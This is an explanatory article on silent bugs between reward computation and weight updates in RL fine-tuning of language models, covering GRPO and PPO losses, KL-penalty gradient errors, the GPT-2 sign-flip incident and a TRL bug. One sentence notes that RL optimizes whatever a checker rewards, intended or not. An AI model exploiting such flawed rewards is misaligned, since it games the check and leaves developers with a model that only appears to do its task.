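# Silent bugs between the reward signal and the gradient update in RL fine-tuning

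## What happens between a reward and a change in the model's weights?

Once a language model can write fluent text, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning to make it better at mathematics, programming or following instructions. The model writes answers, a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the training software changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Getting from the score to the new weights takes a long chain of calculations, usually in two separate programs. A mistake in this chain is often a silent bug: it produces no error message, and training continues with charts that look plausible even though the update to the weights is wrong.

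### From the prompt to the advantage

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a math problem. An inference engine, a program that generates text quickly (vLLM and SGLang are common ones), loads the model's current weights and samples several answers, called rollouts. It generates each rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model serves as a policy, which is a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a now standard method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), used 64 sampled answers per question in its experiments.

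Each rollout then gets a reward. For problems with a checkable solution, a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the generated code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys a fast-growing literature on errors in these programs, which matter because RL optimizes whatever the checker rewards, intended or not. This report covers bugs that arise after the reward is computed and would do damage even if every reward were correct, so it takes the reward as given from here on.

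A reward of 1 carries little information if the model solves the problem every time. Training methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the result is the advantage. GRPO takes the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method GRPO is based on, trains a second model to predict the baseline, which takes a lot of memory.

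### From the advantage to the loss

The policy gradient turns advantages into a direction for the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the model earns with them. $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a rollout of $|y|$ tokens. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the rollout's tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy assigns to $y_t$, and its logarithm is the log-probability. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest. The update raises the log-probability of every token in a better-than-average rollout and lowers it in a worse-than-average one, in proportion to the advantage.

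The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization from its introductory RL course, uses this to show that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimate less noisy. The chapter also shows the formula in code, which multiplies each log-probability by its weight, averages the results, and negates the average. The minus sign is needed because optimizers minimize, and without it training would push expected reward down.

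The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}$ denotes an average over rollouts from the policy with its current weights, a condition that is easy to overlook. Training on such rollouts is called on-policy, while training on samples from any other distribution is off-policy and needs a correction.

Most systems go off-policy on purpose, because generating text is slow. They split a large batch of rollouts into several parts and update the weights after each, so the later parts come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO and GRPO compensate with an importance ratio and limit its effect by clipping. The GRPO loss is

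$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. Clipping limits this ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) uses $\varepsilon=0.2$. With that value, clipping and the minimum in the objective together stop a token with a positive advantage from contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8.

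The term $\beta D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty. $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. *DeepSeekMath* uses $D=q-\log q-1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. PPO fine-tuning traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO puts it directly into the loss instead. An error in the advantage therefore distorts the penalty in PPO but not in GRPO.

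The gradient comes from a different program than the rollouts did. The trainer (FSDP and Megatron are common choices) runs each rollout through its own copy of the model to obtain log-probabilities that it can differentiate. For $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, some systems use the values that the inference engine recorded while sampling, and others let the trainer compute them afresh before the first update. On paper this makes no difference. In practice the two programs differ in their numerical code and give the same token slightly different probabilities at the same weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, therefore split the full ratio in two:

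$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

$\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the probability the inference engine computed at sampling time, and the trainer computes both $\pi$ terms. The factor $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ measures the training-inference mismatch, and $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ measures policy lag, the change in the weights since sampling. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, include both factors in the GRPO objective. They clip the lag factor as above and multiply each token's term by the mismatch factor. Zheng and colleagues call training on-policy when only the mismatch factor differs from 1, but Yu and colleagues call it off-policy.

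Even when implemented correctly, this loss is an approximation. The reward belongs to the whole answer, so an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. That product varies widely, so the loss uses one ratio per token instead. Zheng and colleagues show that the token-level version matches the exact one to first order, as long as every ratio stays close to 1. Even small deviations can add up, since a thousand ratios of 1.001 multiply to about 2.7, while the first-order estimate is 2. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so their deviations partly cancel, but the ratios still need to stay closer to 1 in long answers than in short ones.

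### From the loss to new weights

The sums in the loss should cover exactly the tokens that the model wrote. The trainer's input also contains prompts and the filler tokens that pad short answers to the length of the longest, so a mask of ones and zeros marks which tokens count. Huang and colleagues describe a classic mistake in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. Many programmers reuse the end-of-text token as filler, so the mask also removes the real end-of-text token from each answer, and the model does not learn to stop. A mask of only zeros would remove every token and yield a gradient of zero, which the software would accept as valid. Verma (2026) devotes a chapter of *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, to a masking bug that silently breaks supervised fine-tuning.

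Next the trainer averages over the tokens in each rollout. Dividing by the rollout's length $|y_i|$ gives each rollout the same total weight, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. A large batch rarely fits into memory, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a bug in this step in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. In one memory-saving configuration, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer, the component that converts gradients into weight changes, because the code that copied gradients to it was in the wrong branch of a conditional. The paper found the bug in supervised training.

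After the optimizer step, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine and the next round begins. If the copy arrives late, the engine keeps sampling from the old policy. In asynchronous systems, where generation and training overlap, several versions of the weights may contribute to a single answer. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) notes that people eventually use the inference engine's version of the policy. An improvement that appears only in the trainer's calculations doesn't help them.

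### Four rollouts, with the right sign and the wrong one

Suppose four rollouts for one prompt earn the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. These figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) also points out. Dividing the squared deviations by four, as the code of Huang and colleagues does, gives the values above, while dividing by three gives +1.5 and −0.5. Zheng and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. In all three cases, the signs are the same and the correct answer's advantage is three times the size of each wrong answer's.

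The effect on probabilities is easiest to see in a minimal version of the example, where each answer is a single token and the model can give only these four, starting at 25% each. Before the first update all ratios are 1, so clipping does nothing, and the KL penalty is zero if the policy still equals the reference model. One gradient step then changes the raw score behind each answer by a quarter of its advantage, times the step size. A step size of 1, far larger than any real run would use, gives the following probabilities.

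| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | After the correct update | After the update with a flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 25% | 37% | 16% |
| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0 | −0.58 | 25% | 21% | 28% |

The flipped update makes the right answer less likely and all the wrong ones more likely, and repeating it would drive the right answer's probability towards zero. A flipped sign caused a GPT-2 model at OpenAI to write the text its labellers rated worst. Yet the loss logged at the moment of the update would be 0 for both the correct and the flipped update, because with all ratios at 1 the loss is minus the average advantage, and the advantages of a group always sum to zero.

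The effect of a sign error also depends on where it occurs. If the code inverts the advantages before clipping, the clip still works, and the right answer's token stops contributing once its ratio has fallen to 0.8. If the code instead omits the minus sign in front of the whole loss, the minimum selects the unclipped term when the ratio moves in the harmful direction. The clip then never limits the change, however many updates the trainer makes on that batch.

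Other errors enter the path at other points and do less obvious things to the same four rollouts.

| Kind of error | Where it enters | Effect on the four rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The advantage, or the minus in front of the loss | The right answer becomes less likely |
| Loss formula | Clipping, KL penalty, averaging over tokens | The advantages reach the weights in the wrong proportions, or an unintended pull competes with them |
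| Probabilities | Log-probabilities in the trainer, and the ratios built on them | Tokens get too much or too little weight although the advantages are right |
| Token record | The stored tokens and the mask | The +1.73 lands on tokens the model did not write, or misses some it did |
| Age of the sample | Reuse of a batch, late copying of weights | The four answers describe what an older policy would write |

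### Why such errors stay hidden

Software engineers distinguish silent bugs from crashes. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes them as bugs, such as wrong gradients, that have no immediate or obvious symptoms. It argues that no universal test can catch them all, because the correct output depends on the operation and its context. *TTrace* (2025), a checking tool for distributed training, detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models, and found 3 new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In RL fine-tuning, it is useful to define a silent bug slightly more narrowly, as an error that makes the update wrong while training continues with plausible measurements. This includes bugs that only slow learning as well as those that reverse it.

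Supervised training has silent bugs too, as the DeepSpeed case shows, so its difference from RL is one of degree. But in a supervised run the data stay fixed and the loss measures how well the model predicts them, so an engineer can run a suspect program and a trusted one on the same examples and compare the losses.

The training data in RL isn't fixed. After one wrong update, the model writes different answers, and those answers become the next training set. Two runs that differ by a single bug soon train on different text, which makes it hard to tell the bug's effect from ordinary randomness. The loss doesn't help either. OpenAI's chapter warns that "the loss function means nothing" and does not approximate the expected reward. It recommends watching the average return, meaning the reward, instead.

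Watching the reward is better advice, but it can also miss bugs. A small step raises the expected reward whenever it points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. If a bug reversed the sign for a random fifth of otherwise similar tokens, the expected gradient would keep its direction and lose 40% of its length. The reward would still rise, but more slowly, and without a correct run for comparison, nobody would know how fast it should have risen. The DeepSpeed bug would have much the same effect on the four rollouts if each were in its own micro-batch. The optimizer would receive only the first rollout's gradient, but that would still help by making either the right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

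*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examined the first ten steps of training a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on school mathematics. For 17.3% of the tokens, the log-probability moved against the sign of the advantage. With an inference engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly, the log-probability of every token moved in the right direction. In a separate experiment with a larger model, the run with mismatched engines improved at first and began to degrade only after step 280, so its reward curve would have looked normal until then.

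Achiam (2018) wrote in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* that broken RL code "almost always fails silently", meaning that it runs without errors while the agent never learns its task. He also warned that code with a serious bug sometimes works in one environment, and that reading it line by line can be the only way to find the bug. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a silent bug in TRL, a popular library for RL fine-tuning. The loss fell and the policy appeared to improve, but the gradient was wrong throughout the affected runs. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification.

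## How did a flipped sign lead GPT-2 to write the text its labellers rated worst?

In the example with four rollouts, the flipped update moved probability from the right answer to three wrong ones because those were the only other outputs available. A real language model can write anything, including nonsense, so a sign error doesn't by itself determine what it will write. In a well-known case at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write cheerfully and in one run got the opposite (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

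A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters received an excerpt from a book and continued it by 24 tokens. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score any continuation, and PPO trained GPT-2 to raise the score. In a normal run with 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

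A refactor, which is meant to rewrite code without changing its behaviour, flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt was. The researchers found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

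### Why the text stayed fluent

The KL penalty sat inside the reward that PPO maximized:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of excerpt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\rho$ is the reference model, GPT-2 before RL. The penalty applies to texts that the policy writes more often than the reference model would. Labellers judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

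The policy is at its optimum when moving a little probability from one text to another no longer raises the average of $R$. This is the case when $r-\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ has the same value for every text. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula in the paper:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that one still has to divide by the sum over all texts to make the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward changes sign and the KL penalty keeps working, the optimum becomes

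$$\pi_{\mathrm{flipped}}(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula still has the reference probability as a factor, so texts that GPT-2 would almost never write stay rare. Low-scoring texts that it might write become common.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference model can produce three continuations, plus a string of gibberish with a probability of one in a billion. The formula multiplies the explicit text's probability by $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, when the sign is right, and by $e^{6}$, or about 403, when it is wrong.

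| Continuation | Reward | Reference model | Optimum with the right sign | Optimum with the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +1 | 60% | 92% | 2% |
| Neutral | 0 | 39% | 8% | 9% |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1% | 0.0005% | 90% |
| Gibberish | −3 | 0.0000001% | practically 0% | 0.000009% |

The gibberish gets the same factor of 403 as the explicit text but still appears only about once in 11 million continuations. To become as common as the explicit text, it would need a reward of about −11, which would be extreme because the reward model's scores were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own continuations. With a weaker penalty, such as the starting $\beta$ of 0.15 that Huang and colleagues report for OpenAI's style tasks, a reward of about −5.4 would be enough.

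The exponential also helps explain why the model settled on explicit text rather than sad text, which is surely much more common in books. If a sad continuation had a reference probability of 30% and a reward of −1, the reversed optimum at a $\beta$ of 0.5 would give the explicit text nearly twice as much weight as the sad text, although the reference model writes the explicit text 30 times less often. At a $\beta$ of 0.25, the explicit text would have about 100 times the weight of the sad text.

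The penalty was loose enough to allow this. In their reported sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over the policy's own samples, at 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If a policy writes only one kind of text but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within that kind, its KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of such texts in the reference model's output. Ten nats correspond to a share of about 1 in 22,000. Even if explicit continuations were that rare in GPT-2's normal output, the model could have written nothing else without exceeding the target. The gibberish in the table would need almost 21 nats.

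### Why one flip would have produced gibberish

Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. This makes sense if "the reward" means $R$, the sum that includes the KL penalty, because reversing $R$ turns the penalty into a bonus for unlikely text. In the example, a policy that always wrote the gibberish would earn a bonus of $0.5\times\ln(10^9)$, or about 10.4, compared with 2.3 for the explicit text and 0.3 for the cheerful text. Differences of a few points in the score are too small to offset these gaps, and strings even less likely than the gibberish would earn a larger bonus.

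With $k$ standing for $\log(\pi/\rho)$, the possible sign errors are:

| What the code reverses | What PPO then maximizes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $r-\beta k$ | Fluent and cheerful |
| Only the score | $-r-\beta k$ | Fluent and bad |
| Only the KL penalty | $r+\beta k$ | Incoherent |
| The whole of $R$ | $-r+\beta k$ | Incoherent |
| The KL penalty, then the whole of $R$ | $-r-\beta k$ | Fluent and bad |

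The last row best fits the paper's account. In that row, the bug flips the sign of the score once and the sign of the KL penalty twice, so the penalty still works as intended. If the bug had flipped each sign once, PPO would have maximized $-r+\beta k$, and the text should have been incoherent.

OpenAI's released code is consistent with this reading. According to Huang and colleagues, it computes a KL term for each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one, so a later reversal of the combined rewards would affect both. Their explanation itself omits the minus sign in the formula for $R$, adding $\beta$ times the difference in log-probabilities to the score. Implementing that sentence literally would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

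In a separate experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without a KL penalty to maximize the score from a classifier that estimates how likely a product review is to be positive. For three unrelated excerpts, the model wrote the same text, "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive. With a bonus for varied output, the model still wrote gibberish. The sign of the reward was correct in this experiment, so removing the penalty was enough to make the output incoherent.

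A reversed penalty should do at least as much damage, and the automatic adjustment of $\beta$ would make it worse. The adjustment raises $\beta$ by up to 2% per step whenever the policy is too far from the reference model, which normally pulls the policy back. With a reversed penalty, raising $\beta$ would push the policy further away, and $\beta$ could double in about 35 steps. In the actual incident the penalty apparently still worked, so the adjustment would have kept the model as close to normal English as in a run without the bug.

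Fluent bad text doesn't always require a second flip. GRPO keeps the KL penalty in a separate loss term, one of the two designs that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare, so reversing only the advantages would leave the penalty intact and could produce such text. Many current recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. A sign error there would reward failure with nothing to keep the text close to the reference model. If a program scores every wrong answer as 0, the error would reward fluent mistakes and gibberish equally.

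### What the authors did not publish

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same work, describes the bug in almost the same words. Neither account shows the code change, the faulty model's samples or its training curves, so the double reversal is an interpretation. Flipping only the score would have led to the same result, and the main reason to prefer the double reversal is OpenAI's remark that the KL penalty changed sign too.

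It's also unclear how the labellers showed disapproval. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says the instructions told them to give explicit text "very low ratings", but in the published method labellers only chose the best of four texts. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The faulty run may date from that time, or the paper may use "ratings" loosely.

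In a popular retelling, the video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Writer and Jai blame a typo that one researcher made before going home for the night. The paper mentions a refactor but doesn't identify who changed the code or give a date. Writer and Jai acknowledge that OpenAI never revealed the details and that a deleted minus sign is only a plausible guess. Their account of the mechanism, in which the error affects both the KL penalty and the total, matches the double reversal above.

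The script goes further beyond the evidence when it describes labellers rating the explicit texts down and each bad rating driving the model to write more of them. This could only happen if labellers were judging the model's output while it trained. Ziegler and colleagues used this online data collection in only some experiments, and they don't say whether this was one of them. Their proposed remedy suggests, but doesn't prove, that labellers could see the samples.

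Even with online collection, the feedback loop would have been weaker than in the script if the labellers were choosing among four texts, because once all four were explicit, their choice would show only which one was least bad. Some comparisons did mix two texts from the original model with two from the current one, and those could have taught the reward model more about explicit text. But the run would still have gone wrong without a feedback loop if the reward model had already learned to score explicit text very low and then stayed fixed.

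### A cord for the labellers

Toyota's assembly lines have an Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop production when something looks wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could have prevented the incident by letting any labeller stop training.

This would have been easy to add to an online run. The software already paused training when labels fell too far behind schedule, and OpenAI reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and receiving its label. A labeller who kept seeing explicit continuations of harmless excerpts would have had good reason to pull the cord, and the run could have ended while the authors slept. But someone would still have had to realize that the explicit text was a fault. The instructions had warned labellers about explicit content, so some might have thought it was a normal part of the job.

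The cord would not have helped in an offline run, where labellers see only the original model's texts and finish before RL begins. It also fits poorly with the paper's own recommendation. The paper reports that online collection was hard to debug and recommends working in batches instead. People label a set of samples, the reward model stays fixed during training, and labellers see new samples only afterwards. A labeller could then prevent the next round of training but not the one that had already gone wrong. When a program checks the answers, as in most training on mathematics, there may be no labellers to pull the cord.

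Labellers with a cord to stop training would also miss subtle errors. Two labellers picked the same text as the most positive of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. With so much disagreement, a single labeller has little chance of noticing that a model is improving too slowly. The GPT-2 bug was unusually easy to see because it drove the model to an extreme named in the instructions.

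In an online run, an automatic alarm might have worked better than a cord. Some comparisons included texts from both the original and the current model, which showed how often the current one won. With a reversed reward, that win rate should fall far below 50%, and the software could have stopped the training without waiting for anyone to complain. Checking a single update, or a short control run with a known reward, could have exposed the wrong sign before the full run began.

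## Which errors in the loss calculation let training look normal?

Unlike the bug in GPT-2, many errors in the loss preserve the sign of each advantage. They change how much each token counts or what the KL penalty constrains, and the model can still improve at its task.

### A KL penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

The KL penalty is supposed to limit $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's samples, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. Training software can't sum over every possible text, so it estimates this average from sampled tokens. Practitioners mostly use three estimates, which John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described in a blog post. As before, $q$ is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's.

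| Estimate | Formula | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log q$ | The KL divergence |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log q)^2$ | Roughly the KL divergence, if the two models are close |
| k3 | $q-\log q-1$ | The KL divergence, usually with less noise than k1 |

GRPO uses the k3 KL estimator. Its average equals the KL divergence because $q$ averages to 1 over the policy's samples, so the extra $q-1$ term averages to zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the short proof.

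The trouble starts when a programmer puts one of these estimates into the loss and lets the software differentiate it. The KL divergence depends on the weights in two ways: they determine the log-ratio of each text, and they determine which texts the policy samples. Automatic differentiation misses the second dependence, since the sampled text reaches the trainer as fixed data. Writing the average as a sum and applying the product rule shows what gets lost:

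$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Differentiating k1 on samples gives only the sum on the right. That sum is zero, because $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$ and the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes it the gradient of a constant. The true gradient comes entirely from the other sum. On average, a k1 loss therefore doesn't pull the policy towards the reference model, however large $\beta$ is. At the first update on a batch, it has the same effect as subtracting $\beta$ from every advantage. Like any constant baseline, this leaves the expected update unchanged, but a badly chosen constant makes the update noisier.

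The derivative of k3 is $(1-q)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 again averages to zero, which leaves

$$-\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of a KL divergence with the two models swapped. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls the resulting restraint on the policy incidental. Multiplying the extra $q-1$ by 5 or by 0 would still leave the estimate right on average, but the restraint would become five times as strong or vanish.

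Although k2 has the wrong value, differentiating it gives the right gradient. Its derivative is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the true gradient is the average of this term. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds a training loss on this property.

PPO fine-tuning traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, which causes the opposite problem. The software treats the estimate as a fixed number and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi$. This captures the effect on sampling but omits the derivative of the estimate itself. For k1 the omitted part is zero, so OpenAI's GPT-2 setup had the right KL gradient whenever its signs were right. For k3 the omitted part is the swapped gradient, so the software computes the true gradient minus the swapped one.

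The table shows how much this matters for a token with only two options, A and B. It gives the gradient of each penalty with respect to the raw score of option A. In every row the policy favours A more than the reference model does, so a positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model and a negative one pushes it further away.

| Reference's probability of A | Policy's probability of A | Right gradient | k1 in the loss | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
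|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.0003 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.198 | 0 | 0.400 | −0.202 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.490 | −0.445 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.149 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.659 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, using k3 in the loss works as well as using the true KL gradient. Further away, k3 corrects too strongly when the policy rarely produces an option that is likely under the reference model, and too weakly when the policy often produces one that is unlikely under it. The correction is too weak because the coefficient $1-q$ can never exceed 1. The gibberish in the GPT-2 example had a reference probability of one in a billion, so the correct coefficient would be almost 21 if the policy always produced it.

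Putting k3 in the loss also changes the optimum. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward model in the GPT-2 example had wrongly given the gibberish a reward of +5, with $\beta$ still at 0.5 and all signs correct. At the optimum, gibberish would make up 0.0005% of the output under the intended penalty, but 89% with k3 in the loss. The explicit text would also be over 100 times as common as intended, though still only 0.06% of the output. A real run might never reach this optimum, because the policy would first have to sample a one-in-a-billion string. Even so, the swapped penalty gives little protection against improbable text that the reward overrates, and that protection is much of the reason developers use a KL penalty.

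Tang and Munos confirmed in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs that the policy trained with k3 in the loss settled at the swapped optimum instead of the intended one. When they minimized a k1 loss with no reward, the policy drifted away from its target.

Another error affects longer texts. Each token influences which tokens follow it, and so how far the policy will stray later in the answer. The full gradient therefore multiplies each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, but a loss that handles every token separately uses only the token's own log-ratio. If the second-to-last token has a log-ratio of 0.1 and the last has 2.0, the earlier token's coefficient should be 2.1, but the token-by-token loss makes it 0.1.

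Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, another open-source library, among the projects that these errors might affect. It is less clear whether k3 in the loss is a bug. *DeepSeekMath* specifies it, so comparing the code with the paper would find nothing wrong. Tang and Munos insist that it is a bug, while Zhang and colleagues, writing at about the same time, discussed the swapped KL as one design among several. Calling it a bug seems right for anyone who wanted the optimum with the exponential from the previous section, but too strong for someone who chose the swapped divergence knowingly. In June 2026, *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* still described KL terms applied directly to the loss as common practice in GRPO implementations, and derived replacements for them.

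### One ratio for the whole answer

After the first update on a batch, its samples come from an older policy, and even the value of k3 is off. DeepSeek corrected this in the report on its V3.2 model. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, the part of the TRL documentation that links each feature to a paper, the corrected penalty for the token at position $t$ is

$$D_t=\rho_t\,(q_t-\log q_t-1)$$

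where $\rho_t$ is the token's importance ratio from the GRPO loss.

The importance ratio corrects the gradient as well as the value. Because the samples now come from a fixed distribution, the software can differentiate inside the average without losing any terms. The derivative of $D_t$ is $\rho_t$ times the sum of two parts: the derivative of k3, and k3 times $\nabla\log\pi$. Putting k3 in the loss captures only the first part, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. The correction therefore matters even at the first update, when every ratio is 1. It still treats each token separately, so it doesn't account for a token's influence on later ones.

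TRL also supports GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO that uses one ratio for a whole answer. That ratio is the geometric mean of the $T$ token ratios:

$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

*Evaluation Blindness* reports that when users selected this option, TRL also put the answer-wide ratio into the KL correction, where the token's own ratio belongs. This is the bug that a contributor found by checking the code against DeepSeek's specification, and the paper identifies it as pull request 6594.

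Suppose the model sampled a batch while it still had the reference model's weights, and a two-token answer in that batch has ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1, so the correction disappears.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio $\rho_t$ | 0.5 | 2 | |
| k3 without correction | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Penalty with the token's own ratio | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.540 |
| Penalty with the geometric mean | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
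| Gradient with the token's own ratio | −0.35 | +1.39 | |
| Gradient with the geometric mean | −0.75 | +0.75 | |

The gradients are taken with respect to each token's log-probability, for software that also differentiates the ratio, as GSPO does. The faulty penalty is only 7% too small in total, but its gradient is more than twice the correct size for token 1 and little more than half the correct size for token 2. At the first update on a batch, the penalty's value would be right but its gradient would still be wrong, because the answer's average k3 would replace each token's own k3 in one of the gradient's two terms.

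*Evaluation Blindness*, the published account of this bug, needs some care because it has a single author and its formulas don't quite match those in TRL's documentation. It describes the faulty ratio as an arithmetic mean, which would be 1.25 in the example, and it divides by the reference model's probability instead of the old policy's. Only the old policy's probability gives the right average on samples from the old policy. The paper also calls the specification DeepSeek-V3 and cites the same work for it as for GRPO itself, whereas Hugging Face attributes the correction to DeepSeek-V3.2. The documentation supports the paper's main point, that the correct ratio is the one for each token, but it doesn't independently confirm what the old code did.

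The claim about who was affected looks too broad as well. A run would have needed the sequence option, a positive $\beta$ and the KL correction together, but the paper counts every GRPO run that used the sequence option before the fix. Hugging Face's suggested settings for reproducing GSPO set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL term and therefore the bug. Runs can more easily combine all three settings by accident now that TRL turns the correction on by default.

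### An average of averages

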